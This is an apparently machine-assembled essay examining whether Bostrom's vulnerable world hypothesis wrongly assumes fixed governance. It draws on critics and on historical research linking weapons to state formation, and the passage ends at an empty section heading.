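# Does the vulnerable world hypothesis wrongly hold governance fixed? The objection from institutional adaptation

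## What is the semi-anarchic default condition?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that technological progress will sooner or later make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world acquires far stronger policing and global governance than it has now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and gave it its standard form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019). He calls the world's current state, weakly policed and weakly coordinated, the "semi-anarchic default condition". Much of the later debate is about that term, because critics object that Bostrom assumes technology will advance while institutions stay the same.

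Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a large urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of gray (mildly harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. He uses "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas, organizational techniques and ideologies as well as machines.

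Loosely, the hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, it is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make civilizational devastation extremely likely, unless the world "sufficiently exits" its semi-anarchic default condition. The hypothesis gives no date, and how much the world would have to change depends on the particular danger. Civilization could survive even if the hypothesis is true, because the world could make that exit. Bostrom calls the world stabilized with respect to a vulnerability once it has left the default condition in a way that keeps that vulnerability from ending in catastrophe.

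"Devastation" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. At today's population, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion people. That is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the loss was gone within a few years. Bostrom also names a variant of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at human extinction. He chose the lower threshold because he wants to know how bad things would have to get before drastic surveillance or a world government looked like the lesser evil, and he thinks that point comes well short of extinction.

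### The three features

Preventive policing is a state's capacity to detect and stop illegal acts before anyone carries them out. This capacity is limited in the default condition, though Bostrom uses an unusual standard. He counts it as limited unless surveillance and interception make it "virtually impossible" for an individual or small group to break the law, particularly by acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. No state comes near this standard, since even well-run countries have murders.

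Limited global governance is a similar weakness at the international level. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states or to protect what they hold in common, especially when governments see vital security interests at stake. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a popular restatement, Bostrom and van der Merwe define effective global governance as a world order with a single decision-making entity. They say this entity could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon, or a very robust system of cooperation between states.

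The last feature, diverse motivations, concerns people rather than institutions. The world contains many actors, both states and individuals, with the usual range of human motives. Many of them act largely from self-interest. A few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it, and Bostrom calls this group the apocalyptic residual. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which in a population of eight billion means over eight thousand people. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković warns against treating the group as fixed, since people enter and leave it, and proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant part of it.

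Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom uses the word more broadly. He treats anarchy as a matter of degree, hence the "semi-", and applies the term both "at the top", because nobody can reliably restrain governments, and "at the bottom", because governments cannot perfectly restrain individuals. Murders that a competent state fails to prevent are an example of anarchy at the bottom. The harm is limited because one murderer can usually kill only a few people. If individuals had much greater means of destruction, the same lapse in control could let one of them destroy a city.

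Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that this definition describes a civilization mostly by what it lacks. The default condition therefore covers a huge range of governments. It includes both the states of 1800 and those of today, because neither group comes close to near-perfect prevention or reliable cooperation on security.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main illustration begins in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Later work showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had required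 only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

Szilard could not have kept that secret for long. To persuade colleagues not to publish, he would have to tell them why, which would spread the idea. If he kept quiet, someone else would stumble on it. If the government banned nuclear physics, the excluded physicists would try to guess why. Even if it confiscated glass and batteries, pieces would remain everywhere. Sooner or later some people would build the device, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. No attacker would need to destroy more than one city or know about the others. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, society carries on without electricity or glass, with informant networks, police raids and on-the-spot execution of people who hold forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, order breaks down completely.

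Nobody in 1933 could have known how the physics would turn out. Nielsen illustrates the good luck by calculating that, if electricity could be converted efficiently into explosive energy, the electricity for a kiloton explosion would cost on the order of $50,000, so energy is not what makes real bombs expensive.

In a TED conversation with Bostrom, *How civilization could destroy itself* (2019), Chris Anderson raised the natural objection that if nuclear explosions were that easy, nature would presumably have set them off long ago, and nobody would be here to discuss them. Bostrom replied that some things are easy to do on purpose but do not happen by chance, such as stacking ten blocks on top of one another. His reply leaves open the possibility of such a shortcut but gives no reason to think it likely.

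### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes is an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to create such a vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape destruction, and the world might not count as vulnerable. It would count as vulnerable if the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions from a single release.

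In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike", an altered Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and missiles are easy to destroy on the ground, so whichever superpower attacks first suffers relatively little damage. Mutual fear is then enough to start a war that neither side wants.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many weak actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive than the real one, and ordinary driving and heating raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three.

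Type-0 covers accidents, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and its first users cause devastation without meaning to. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that converts ordinary matter into "strange matter", destroying the planet. Physicists' analyses put the chance of this at practically nothing, but analyses can contain mistakes. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that the designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. Bostrom explains that they had assumed only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would add to the yield, but the other did too. He reserves Type-0 for bad luck. If rivalry pushed the actors into taking a risk they would jointly have declined, the case is closer to Type-2a.

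### Four routes to stabilization

According to the hypothesis, devastation becomes extremely likely if technological development continues and the default condition persists. The possible remedies are therefore to limit technological development or to change one of the condition's three features, by altering the distribution of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, or establishing effective global governance. Bostrom thinks limiting technology and altering motives offer only partial protection.

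Halting technological development altogether would require nearly ending invention everywhere. Bostrom considers that unrealistic, and so harmful that success would itself be a catastrophe. He does support selective restraint. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, and he favors "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can delay the danger, but it does not solve the problem if destruction stays permanently easier than defense.

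Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up on this route too early. A broken car looks hopeless to its owner but not to a mechanic, who has a rough mental map of what the parts do and which tend to fail. Ćirković wants researchers to build a comparable map of possible technologies so that governments can find the black balls while they are still in the urn. Such a map would be useful even with large gaps. In the easy nukes case, however, nobody could have marked the danger without first doing the physics, which was itself the dangerous step.

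Changing people's motives works least well against Type-1 dangers. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual through persuasion or early intervention would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. The reduction is small because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, and it might take thousands or just one. Halving the residual helps only if the full number of attackers would be enough and half would not. The estimate can be reconstructed by assuming that the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere, measured in powers of ten, within a range that extends three to six powers of ten below the residual's present size. A factor of two is about three tenths of a power of ten, so halving the residual removes between a twentieth and a tenth of the dangerous cases.

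Type-2b cases pose a similar difficulty. Bostrom suspects that half of humanity would take a slightly harmful action for a gain of 1 per cent of income, or perhaps less. If a great rise in altruism doubled the gain needed to persuade them, it would avert only the disasters in which the gain lay between 1 and 2 per cent. Motives matter more in Type-2a cases, where a handful of states hold the destructive power. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if rival states regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do.

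Narrower measures are not general solutions either. Secrecy fails when others can rediscover the idea, and control of materials fails when the materials are already widely available. Deterrence fails against people who do not mind being caught.

That leaves the two governance gaps. For Type-1 dangers, Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software watches the feeds for suspicious activity, and officers can send police or a drone. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, he says that the name is deliberately Orwellian and that he is more or less agnostic about whether such monitoring would be good. Domestic surveillance does little to prevent a safe first strike, because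 the danger comes from states themselves. That calls for global governance, which could forbid every state to use the weapon and send inspectors to check. Some dangers need both remedies, because if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would put everyone at risk.

Bostrom claims that policing and world government together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities". He is right not to say all, because by his own definition well-coordinated actors would also have caused a Type-0 disaster unknowingly. Neither prevents such a disaster unless someone spots the hidden risk first. He adds that both capacities take years to build and may have to exist before a danger is visible.

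Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. Nielsen approves of leaving it open, because a question can be worth asking before anyone can answer it. He also proposes a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which says that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its end near-inevitable, even in the default condition. Many positions lie between the two. In an interview, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), Bostrom judged that AI and biotechnology were still "at least a little bit off" from a stage at which they could destroy civilization. His 2019 paper concludes that the hypothesis gives one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, roughly in proportion to the probability that it is true. He leaves open whether that reason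 outweighs the danger of tyranny.

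## Does the hypothesis really hold governance fixed?

A critic of the vulnerable world hypothesis can agree that easy nukes would ruin a world with today's institutions, but doubt that any future society will still have those institutions when it meets such a danger. Governments react to new weapons with licenses, police units, treaties and inspections, though often late and sometimes badly. According to the objection from institutional adaptation, the hypothesis depends on a static baseline, the assumption that governance stays the same while technology advances. The objection holds that institutions and dangerous technologies actually co-evolve, each altering the other.

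### The objection in numbers

Let d be the level of danger that available technology creates, and g the strength of governance, meaning both policing within states and cooperation between them. H(d, g) is the chance that civilization is devastated within a decade if danger stays at d and governance at g. The decade is arbitrary, though Bostrom suggests that a sufficiently lethal pathogen within reach of small teams would probably destroy civilization within a few years. The hypothesis is that continued development will at some point raise d until H is close to 1, given governance like today's.

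A forecaster needs to know something different, namely the values of H along the path that the world actually follows. On that path g may rise because d has risen. If danger and governance in decade t are d(t) and g(t), the chance of getting through T decades without devastation is the product

(1 − H(d(1), g(1))) × (1 − H(d(2), g(2))) × … × (1 − H(d(T), g(T))).

If we know only that H is near 1 when danger is high and governance is at its present level, we know its value at one point, and the path may never reach that point.

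Suppose H depends only on the gap between danger and governance. H is 0.1 per cent per decade when there is no gap, and each unit of gap multiplies it by ten, up to a ceiling of 99 per cent. Danger starts at 0 and rises by one unit every decade. Governance stays at 0 in one world, while in another it always matches the previous decade's danger.

| Decade | Danger | Governance, fixed | Chance of devastation | Governance, one decade behind | Chance of devastation |
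|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 10% | 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 99% | 2 | 1% |

In the world with fixed governance, the chance of devastation by the end of the fourth decade is about 99 per cent. In the other world, it is 3 per cent after four decades and 9 per cent after a century. Yet H is the same function in both worlds, so in both, a danger of 3 with governance at 0 makes devastation nearly certain. A person who knew only that fact could not tell which world faced the higher risk.

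The numbers are invented, and the better result depends on institutions responding quickly. If institutions ran two decades behind, the chance of devastation within a century would be 57 per cent. If they ran three decades behind, they would still be at 0 in the fourth decade and would do no better than institutions that never changed. Even a world only one decade behind would face a risk of 1 per cent per decade, which makes devastation more likely than not within a thousand years.

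The critic's best argument is that the present condition includes both the level of control institutions have today and some disposition to increase it when danger grows. Describing a house in winter by its indoor temperature, without mentioning the thermostat, would suggest that the pipes will freeze on the first cold night. On this view, "default" ought to mean letting present institutions run, reactions included, and holding them at their present level is not neutral because it leaves out a feature of the world. But institutions, like thermostats, can be slow or broken, and how well they respond is a question for the historical record.

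### Published versions

This formal version is a reconstruction. Several writers have published parts of the objection, usually while making a different point.

Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, comes closest to this objection. He observes that if each draw from the urn were independent, no earlier invention could make a later one safer, which would contradict Bostrom's view that civilization can leave the default condition. A ball's color must therefore depend on which balls were drawn before it. If cheap protection against nuclear blasts had arrived before easy nukes, easy nukes would not have been a black ball. He concludes that when every danger has some possible antidote, such as cheap vaccines or better protective equipment, faster and broader research lowers the risk.

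This is adaptation by inventors rather than by governments, and Tabarrok expects little from governments. He points out that states still subsidize farming and fossil fuels despite the known harm, and argues that a world government would have the same bad incentives. One commenter on his essay replied that discovering an antidote is different from deploying it. An attacker may need to use a dangerous technology only once, in one place, while the protection may have to work continuously and everywhere. The same is true of institutions, since designing a good inspection regime does not put inspectors in laboratories. Tabarrok answered that by "antidote" he means something powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger if both arrived together. That definition answers the objection to his premise, but it leaves open whether such antidotes exist.

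Nielsen questions whether danger and governance are separate. He once thought that the existence of "recipes for ruin", meaning simple and cheap instructions for catastrophe, depended only on the laws of physics and existing technology. He now thinks it also depends on contingent facts about the world. For example, whether a new pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it encounters, and fire is easier to deal with in a city with fire-retardant materials, fire brigades and building laws. The hypothesis is therefore about whole technological environments and which of them civilization can reach "given the governance choices we make".

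If Nielsen is right, d has no value until somebody specifies g. This is most of the adaptation objection, although Nielsen offers it as a clarification and accepts Bostrom's broad framing. Critics should not take too much comfort from it, because vulnerability can also increase without any new technology, as when a city lets its fire brigades decay.

Ćirković argues that the three features of the default condition are "relevant only post hoc", because they concern what people do with a technology once it exists. He says that innovation is itself a semi-anarchic process, and that the phrase "technological development continues" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether anyone is directing that development. If governments can steer research, stronger governance makes dangerous technologies less likely to be developed, and also helps society cope with those that are.

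"Only post hoc" is too strong. Bostrom wants a global authority to be able to regulate races to develop potential black balls, and he says that in some scenarios surveillance would have to be in place before the invention. Ćirković concedes that his mapping of future technologies could fall under Bostrom's call for more risk assessment. He also describes his proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework rather than criticisms of it, so it would be wrong to attribute the objection to him.

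Ćirković also gives a reason to fear adaptation. Governments may strengthen surveillance step by step until society slides toward totalitarianism, repression then radicalizes more people, and the apocalyptic residual grows. In that case H could rise as g rises. His main example is Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. Ćirković does not estimate how quickly the residual would grow, and by Bostrom's reasoning it would have to grow a great deal to raise the risk much. If halving the residual removes 5 or 10 per cent of the Type-1 risk, doubling it adds about as much, and a tenfold increase adds between a sixth and a third. Bostrom accepts the general point in a note, saying that either of his remedies might in theory raise civilization's total vulnerability.

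Other replies concern the inputs to the calculation. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an early response to the paper, Hanson (2018) doubts that small groups are gaining destructive power, because he has never seen a data series that shows it. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapon lethality and found a steep rise up to the hydrogen bomb but no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. This doubt is about the path of d. Hanson is more pessimistic about g, because he worries that existing governance handles extreme scenarios especially badly.

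In *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) asks why terrible events do not happen even though they look feasible and some people want them. They may be harder to bring about than they seem, those who want them may be less competent than people think, or current prevention may work better than people think. Only the last explanation helps the critic, and the absence of catastrophe does not show which one is correct.

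### Three meanings of "default"

How much damage the objection does depends on what "default" means. On one reading, governance stays as it is and devastation follows. That prediction is hard to defend, since few institutions go a century without changing. But the definition consists mostly of absences, as Nielsen remarks, so it covers the states of 1800 as well as today's, and two centuries of institutional growth took place entirely inside the default condition. A defender can therefore admit that governance changes and insist that it never changes enough to leave that condition. To answer this, a critic has to show how far institutions change, which a list of reforms does not establish.

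On a trend reading, the hypothesis assumes that governance improves at its ordinary pace, without extraordinary effort. This fits well with Bostrom's informal statement that destruction is almost certain unless the world adopts "quite extraordinary and historically unprecedented degrees" of policing or global governance. The disagreement is then a factual one about how much institutions will have improved at that pace by the time a black ball appears.

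What the hypothesis claims also depends partly on how we classify governments' reactions to catastrophe. Suppose that terrorists destroy two cities and governments respond with a crash program of universal surveillance. The program is unprecedented in scale, but governments ordinarily react to catastrophes. If such reactions belong to the trend, the hypothesis is very bold, because it implies devastation in spite of them. If they count as extraordinary, the hypothesis is much easier to believe but a poor guide to what will happen.

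Bostrom's wording best supports a conditional reading of the hypothesis, in which the default condition is only a reference point. His definition has an "unless" clause, and when he turns to remedies he restates the danger as conditional on the default condition "persisting". A doctor who says an infection will be fatal without antibiotics is right even if the patient is certain to take them. Likewise, the hypothesis can be true even if institutions are certain to respond in time. On this reading, the adaptation objection cannot refute the hypothesis, because the critic disputes whether the default condition will persist, and Bostrom has not asserted that it will. The critic can still challenge any step from the conditional to a forecast, or to a judgment about how urgently the world should act.

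The conditional reading risks making the hypothesis trivial. The clause requires civilization to exit the default condition "sufficiently", and how much is sufficient depends on the vulnerability. If any measure that turned out to prevent disaster counted as a sufficient exit, the hypothesis would claim only that disaster is likely unless people do enough to prevent it. The same problem came up in the comments on Tabarrok's essay, where one commenter argued that calling something a black ball already assumes that it devastates civilization by default, so protective equipment cannot be the answer to it. Tabarrok replied that surveillance is then necessary only because the definition makes it so.

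Bostrom can avoid the trap because he specifies in advance what would count as leaving the default condition. A world could leave it through policing that makes grave crimes virtually impossible, through a reliable mechanism for solving the gravest disputes between states or, in theory, through a drastic change in the distribution of human motives. A licensing scheme for DNA synthesis machines falls far short of any of these. If societies kept overcoming new dangers with measures of that size, their success would count against the hypothesis. If they survived by building a High-tech Panopticon or a world government, their survival would not count against it, and the critic would have conceded that Bostrom's remedies were the right ones. "Institutions will adapt" could describe either outcome, but only the modest kind of adaptation is an alternative to what he describes.

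An older version of the idea shows how much depends on where the boundary lies. The overview of the hypothesis on LessWrong, an online forum, quotes Bertrand Russell's speech to the House of Lords after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Russell predicted the ruin of cities "unless the world will agree to find a way of abolishing war", and said that making war rare would not be enough. More than eighty years later, there has been no nuclear war, even though the world has not abolished war. Either partial measures helped more than Russell expected, or his prediction may still come true.

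### What Bostrom lets change

Bostrom describes change in several places outside the one-sentence definition, which is evidence against the view, which a critic might hold, that the rest of the paper assumes static institutions. However, the change he describes is not always the kind the critic has in mind.

Bostrom writes of vulnerabilities opening and closing. In the easy nukes story, the vulnerable period begins when someone discovers the easy way to build a nuclear device. It ends when protective technology makes it affordable to stop the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when civilization regresses so far that nobody can build the device. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Only technology changes in this account. Bostrom treats institutional change separately, as stabilization, so the passage only partly answers the critic.

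Bostrom's broad definition of technology makes technology harder to separate from governance, because it includes institutional designs as well as machines. Tabarrok treats new ideas about coordination as balls in the same urn, some of which might be antidotes. On that reading, technology cannot keep developing while knowledge of how to govern stays the same. But a design that nobody adopts leaves the default condition unchanged. Bostrom also introduces the broad definition to say that an institutional design could itself be a black ball.

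In his discussion of slowing dangerous research, Bostrom mentions the possibility of a long-term ("secular") trend "toward civilization becoming more capable of handling black balls". He says that anyone who believes in such a trend may want to delay the riskiest technologies so that they arrive when civilization is better prepared. He does not say that he believes in the trend himself, but he plainly allows for g to rise.

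The trend he mentions is improvement over time, whereas the critic usually means improvement in response to danger. The two have different implications for a pause in dangerous research. If institutions improve as time passes, each added year of pause makes the world safer. If they improve only because danger has risen, a pause helps only until they have caught up with the dangers that already exist.

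Bostrom also considers how societies might respond to danger, and he sketches two ways in which near-total surveillance could come about. Society might drift into it without any shock, because monitoring is convenient and gets cheaper. Or a Type-1 vulnerability might become so obvious that frightened states launch a crash program. He thinks that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This is extreme institutional adaptation, so Bostrom is not holding governance fixed here. But he doubts that such adaptation would occur in every case. Where no undeniable warning comes first, he says, the will to act "may never materialize".

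Bostrom also thinks that states' ability to monitor their own citizens is growing much faster, and more robustly, than any trend toward effective global governance. He confines this claim to the physical world because encryption and anonymity tools make the digital outlook less clear, though he adds that encryption offers little protection from a camera pointed at the keyboard. Surveillance has already grown considerably without any emergency. Nielsen remarks that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the median citizen. Such records are held by a company rather than the police, but they could become part of a state's policing capacity.

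The objection is stronger where governance adapts faster. The main remedy for a Type-1 danger is policing, and there the assumption that governance stays fixed is wrong by Bostrom's own account. The remedy for a safe first strike is cooperation between rival states, where he sees much less change, so the assumption may be a fair approximation. The growth of police powers therefore does little to support the objection in the case of war between great powers.

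Bostrom states the objection himself, in the context of nuclear weapons. He imagines an optimist suggesting that the world failed to remove the risk of nuclear war only because the risk was not great enough, and that a greater one would have produced the necessary will. He replies "Perhaps", but calls this "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". His reason is unrelated to speed. A more dangerous technology may strengthen the will to cooperate, but its other properties can make cooperation harder, for instance by rewarding the state that attacks first or the one that refuses to sign. In terms of the numerical example, a new technology can raise both g and the amount of g that safety requires. The example left out this possibility, which makes the optimistic version less secure than the table suggests. In a note, Bostrom also admits that the record is mixed, citing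 the weak response to global warming and the successful treaty on ozone.

The charge that Bostrom holds governance fixed is mostly unfair. He allows for institutions to drift, panic, improve and lag, but he does not combine these changes into an estimate of how likely the world is to leave the default condition in time if nobody makes a special effort. He can define the hypothesis without that estimate, but his practical conclusions come close to requiring one.

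The problem is Bostrom's claim that the reason for building comprehensive surveillance and global governance is "roughly proportional" to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Suppose that probability is 50 per cent, and treat "extremely likely" devastation as certain unless the world leaves the default condition in time. If the world has a 90 per cent chance of leaving in time, the chance of devastation is 5 per cent. If it has only a 20 per cent chance, the chance of devastation is 40 per cent. The danger is eight times greater in the second case, although the hypothesis is equally probable in both.

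Bostrom could fairly reply that "proportional" allows for other factors, including the chance that institutions fail to respond, which can be implicit in the constant of proportionality. Strong institutions are also still worth wanting even if they may arise without a deliberate push. But the reason to push for them now, at some risk of tyranny, is weaker if they would probably have arisen in time anyway, and an opponent who accepts the whole hypothesis can still reject the push on that ground. Bostrom's case for acting early therefore depends less on the hypothesis than on a separate argument that there may be too little time to build the necessary control once a danger is visible.

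## Do more destructive weapons produce stronger government?

Some historians and political scientists regard new weapons as a main cause of stronger governments. If they are right and the process still operates, dangerous weapons tend to produce the stronger government needed to contain them, and the static baseline leaves out how modern states formed.

### War-making and state-making

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how war builds governments, in "War Making and State Making as Organized Crime" (1985) and *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). A ruler who fights rivals needs money to pay soldiers. To raise it, the ruler has to find out what subjects own, tax it, borrow against future revenue and settle the disputes that follow. This takes clerks, courts and treasuries, which usually outlast the war. Subjects who resist paying may win concessions, including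 a voice in parliament.

The same rulers disarmed rivals at home. Tudor monarchs curbed the private armies of great lords, and Louis XIII's government pulled down castles that France did not need to defend its frontiers. In Bostrom's terms, war reduced anarchy at the bottom because anarchy at the top continued, since rulers wanted control of their own territory partly so they could fight each other. Tilly's mechanism is therefore a reason to expect better policing within states, but not a reason to expect cooperation between them.

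### When weapons outgrow the state

The political scientist Daniel Deudney connects weapons with the size of governments more directly. A central idea of his *Bounding Power* (2007) is "violence interdependence", the extent to which actors can do each other violent harm. When it is low, neighboring governments can each protect their own people, but when weapons can do severe harm over long distances, protection requires a common authority over a wider area.

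The international relations scholar Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, explains Deudney's theory with the example of gunpowder and artillery, which helped late medieval monarchs defeat feudal lords and enlarge their territories. These larger states protected their inhabitants for centuries. Nuclear missiles can now cross a state's borders and destroy it in one blow, so Deudney compares states before the nuclear age to billiard balls and states today to eggs. On this theory, states are now as vulnerable as individuals without a government and have the same reason to accept a common power.

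Deudney favors a union in which states restrain one another rather than an all-powerful world government, which he regards as another threat to security. He claims only that such integration is probable. Wendt explains why the need for a common authority may not produce one. States with nuclear weapons can deter attack by threatening to retaliate, so they may prefer a standoff to giving up sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. Even if every state would gain from a common authority, none can rely on the others' promises until that authority exists to enforce them.

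Bostrom's "safe first strike" would remove the deterrent, but it would also make a common authority harder to create because, as he says, such a weapon rewards whoever attacks first.

Sears (2021), in *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, applies this kind of theory, called historical security materialism, to every human-made threat to civilization's survival. He argues that the available "forces of destruction" determine which political units and methods of protection are viable. On his account, nation-states, the balance of power and the doctrine of self-help fit these new threats less and less well. But an institution can stop being viable long before anyone replaces it. We would also expect a growing mismatch if institutions were adapting too slowly, so Sears's theory that technology shapes governance gives Bostrom considerable support.

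### Wendt's five stages

Wendt himself claims that a world state is inevitable, by which he means a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. In *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) says that countries could still keep their own armies, taxes and schools, provided that none could use force without collective authorization.

Wendt's argument combines arms competition with what Hegel called the struggle for recognition. States that distrust each other look for better weapons, and rivals copy whatever wins, so war between equals becomes more destructive. People and groups also want others to accept them as having rights, and they will fight for that acceptance. As war becomes more destructive, it becomes harder to deny them that acceptance by force.

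Wendt traces the result through five stages:

1. In a system of states, no state recognizes any other's right to exist. Stronger states conquer weaker ones, while equals wear each other out until they agree to mutual recognition.
2. In a society of states, governments respect each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. Citizens do not like dying in these wars, and the cost keeps rising.
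3. In a world society, states settle disputes peacefully, but nobody has promised to help a victim if one state turns aggressive.
4. Under collective security, they make that promise. Any member can still leave and rearm, and weaker states still depend on the goodwill of stronger ones.
5. In a world state, members give up the right to use force on their own authority.

The world can skip stages or slip back, but Wendt thinks every arrangement short of the last is unstable.

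As evidence, Wendt cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BCE, compared with about 200 states today. That is a 3,000-fold fall in 3,000 years, so the number halved about every 260 years. At that rate, getting from 200 states to one would take almost another 2,000 years, much longer than the 100 to 200 years Wendt guesses it will take for a world state to emerge.

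The average may hide periods of much faster change, but recently the number of states has risen. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because of decolonization. Wendt counts this as evidence for his theory, arguing that peoples must win recognition before they will freely join a larger union. He may be right, but if a fall and a rise in the number of states both confirm the theory, we cannot test it by counting states.

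Wendt says his argument doesn't depend on when a world state forms. The date matters for the vulnerable world hypothesis, because a world state that forms after a black ball is drawn would be too late to help. He also concedes in a note that outside shocks, such as an asteroid impact, a plague or ecological collapse, could prevent a world state from forming. But weapons are part of the process he describes, since the arms competition that is supposed to drive states together also produces the means of destroying them first. His claim that a world state is inevitable therefore depends on civilization surviving long enough, which Bostrom doubts.

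### The Turchin studies

Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, has tested with colleagues whether military technology helps explain the growth of states. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) simulated Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. The simulation divided the land into squares 100 kilometers on a side, and each farming square began as an independent society. A society could have or lack "ultrasocial" traits, which are costly norms and institutions that let very large groups cooperate, such as professional bureaucracy and trust between ethnic groups.

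Societies in the model are much more likely to lose these traits than to gain them. Without war, the share of traits present would settle at the probability of gaining a trait divided by the sum of the probabilities of gaining and losing one. If loss were twenty times as likely as gain, that share would be about 5 per cent.

War keeps the share higher. A polity's power increases with its size and its average number of ultrasocial traits. The chance that an attack succeeds is

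(attacker's power − defender's power) / (attacker's power + defender's power),

or zero if the attacker is weaker. An attacker with twice the defender's power therefore wins a third of the time, and one with ten times the power wins about four times in five. The winner annexes the square and may replace its traits with its own. Military technology, which in the model spreads outward from the Eurasian steppe, makes that replacement more likely. So better weapons do not frighten anyone into reform in this simulation. They make defeat more final, and societies with weak institutions lose more often.

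The researchers compared the results with maps of every known state larger than about 100,000 square kilometers. They recorded how often each of 2,647 farming squares lay inside such a state in each of three 1,000-year eras, which gave 7,941 data points.

| Version of the model | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Full model | 65% |
| Mountains give no protection | 48% |
| Military technology starts in random places | 17% |
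| Military technology has no effect on the outcome of conquest | 16% |

The model explained 65 per cent of the variation with well-chosen parameter values, and still explained roughly half or more across a broad range of values. This is good evidence that something spreading from the steppe helped create large states, but weaker evidence that weapons alone did so, because the nomads who brought the weapons also raided and destroyed weak states.

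A later study by Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity in human history* (2022), compared rival theories using more than a hundred variables for 373 societies between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. According to a summary by Turchin's research institute, the Complexity Science Hub (*The Seshat project helps to single out those theories on socio-political evolution*), the best explanation combined rising farm productivity with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. Many other influential theories received little support.

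In *blossoms through time*, a visualization of the data, the Complexity Science Hub explains that the researchers used military technology as a proxy for the intensity of conflict between societies. Before 1900, better weapons and serious warfare usually went together. Nuclear weapons may have changed that, since Wendt thinks their destructiveness has made war between major powers almost impossible. If wars, rather than weapons, made states stronger, weapons too destructive to use may not have the same effect. In the 2013 model, ending conquest would leave only the gain and loss of traits, and cooperation would decline. That model stops at 1500, so it cannot predict the effects of nuclear deterrence, but it gives no reason to expect deterrence to strengthen institutions.

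Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, found little sign of reverse causation, in which strong states were better at acquiring weapons. They scored 46 military technologies as present or absent across 35 regions. World population, closeness to the Silk Routes, iron-working and horse-riding strongly predicted military technology, but a state's own population, territory and sophistication of government did not.

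This finding strengthens the case that weapons changed governments. It also weakens the case for full co-evolution, in which governments also change weapons, because a preindustrial state's institutions apparently made little difference to the weapons it had. Modern states may have more influence because they have laboratories, patents and export controls, but that would be a new development.

### Centuries of delay

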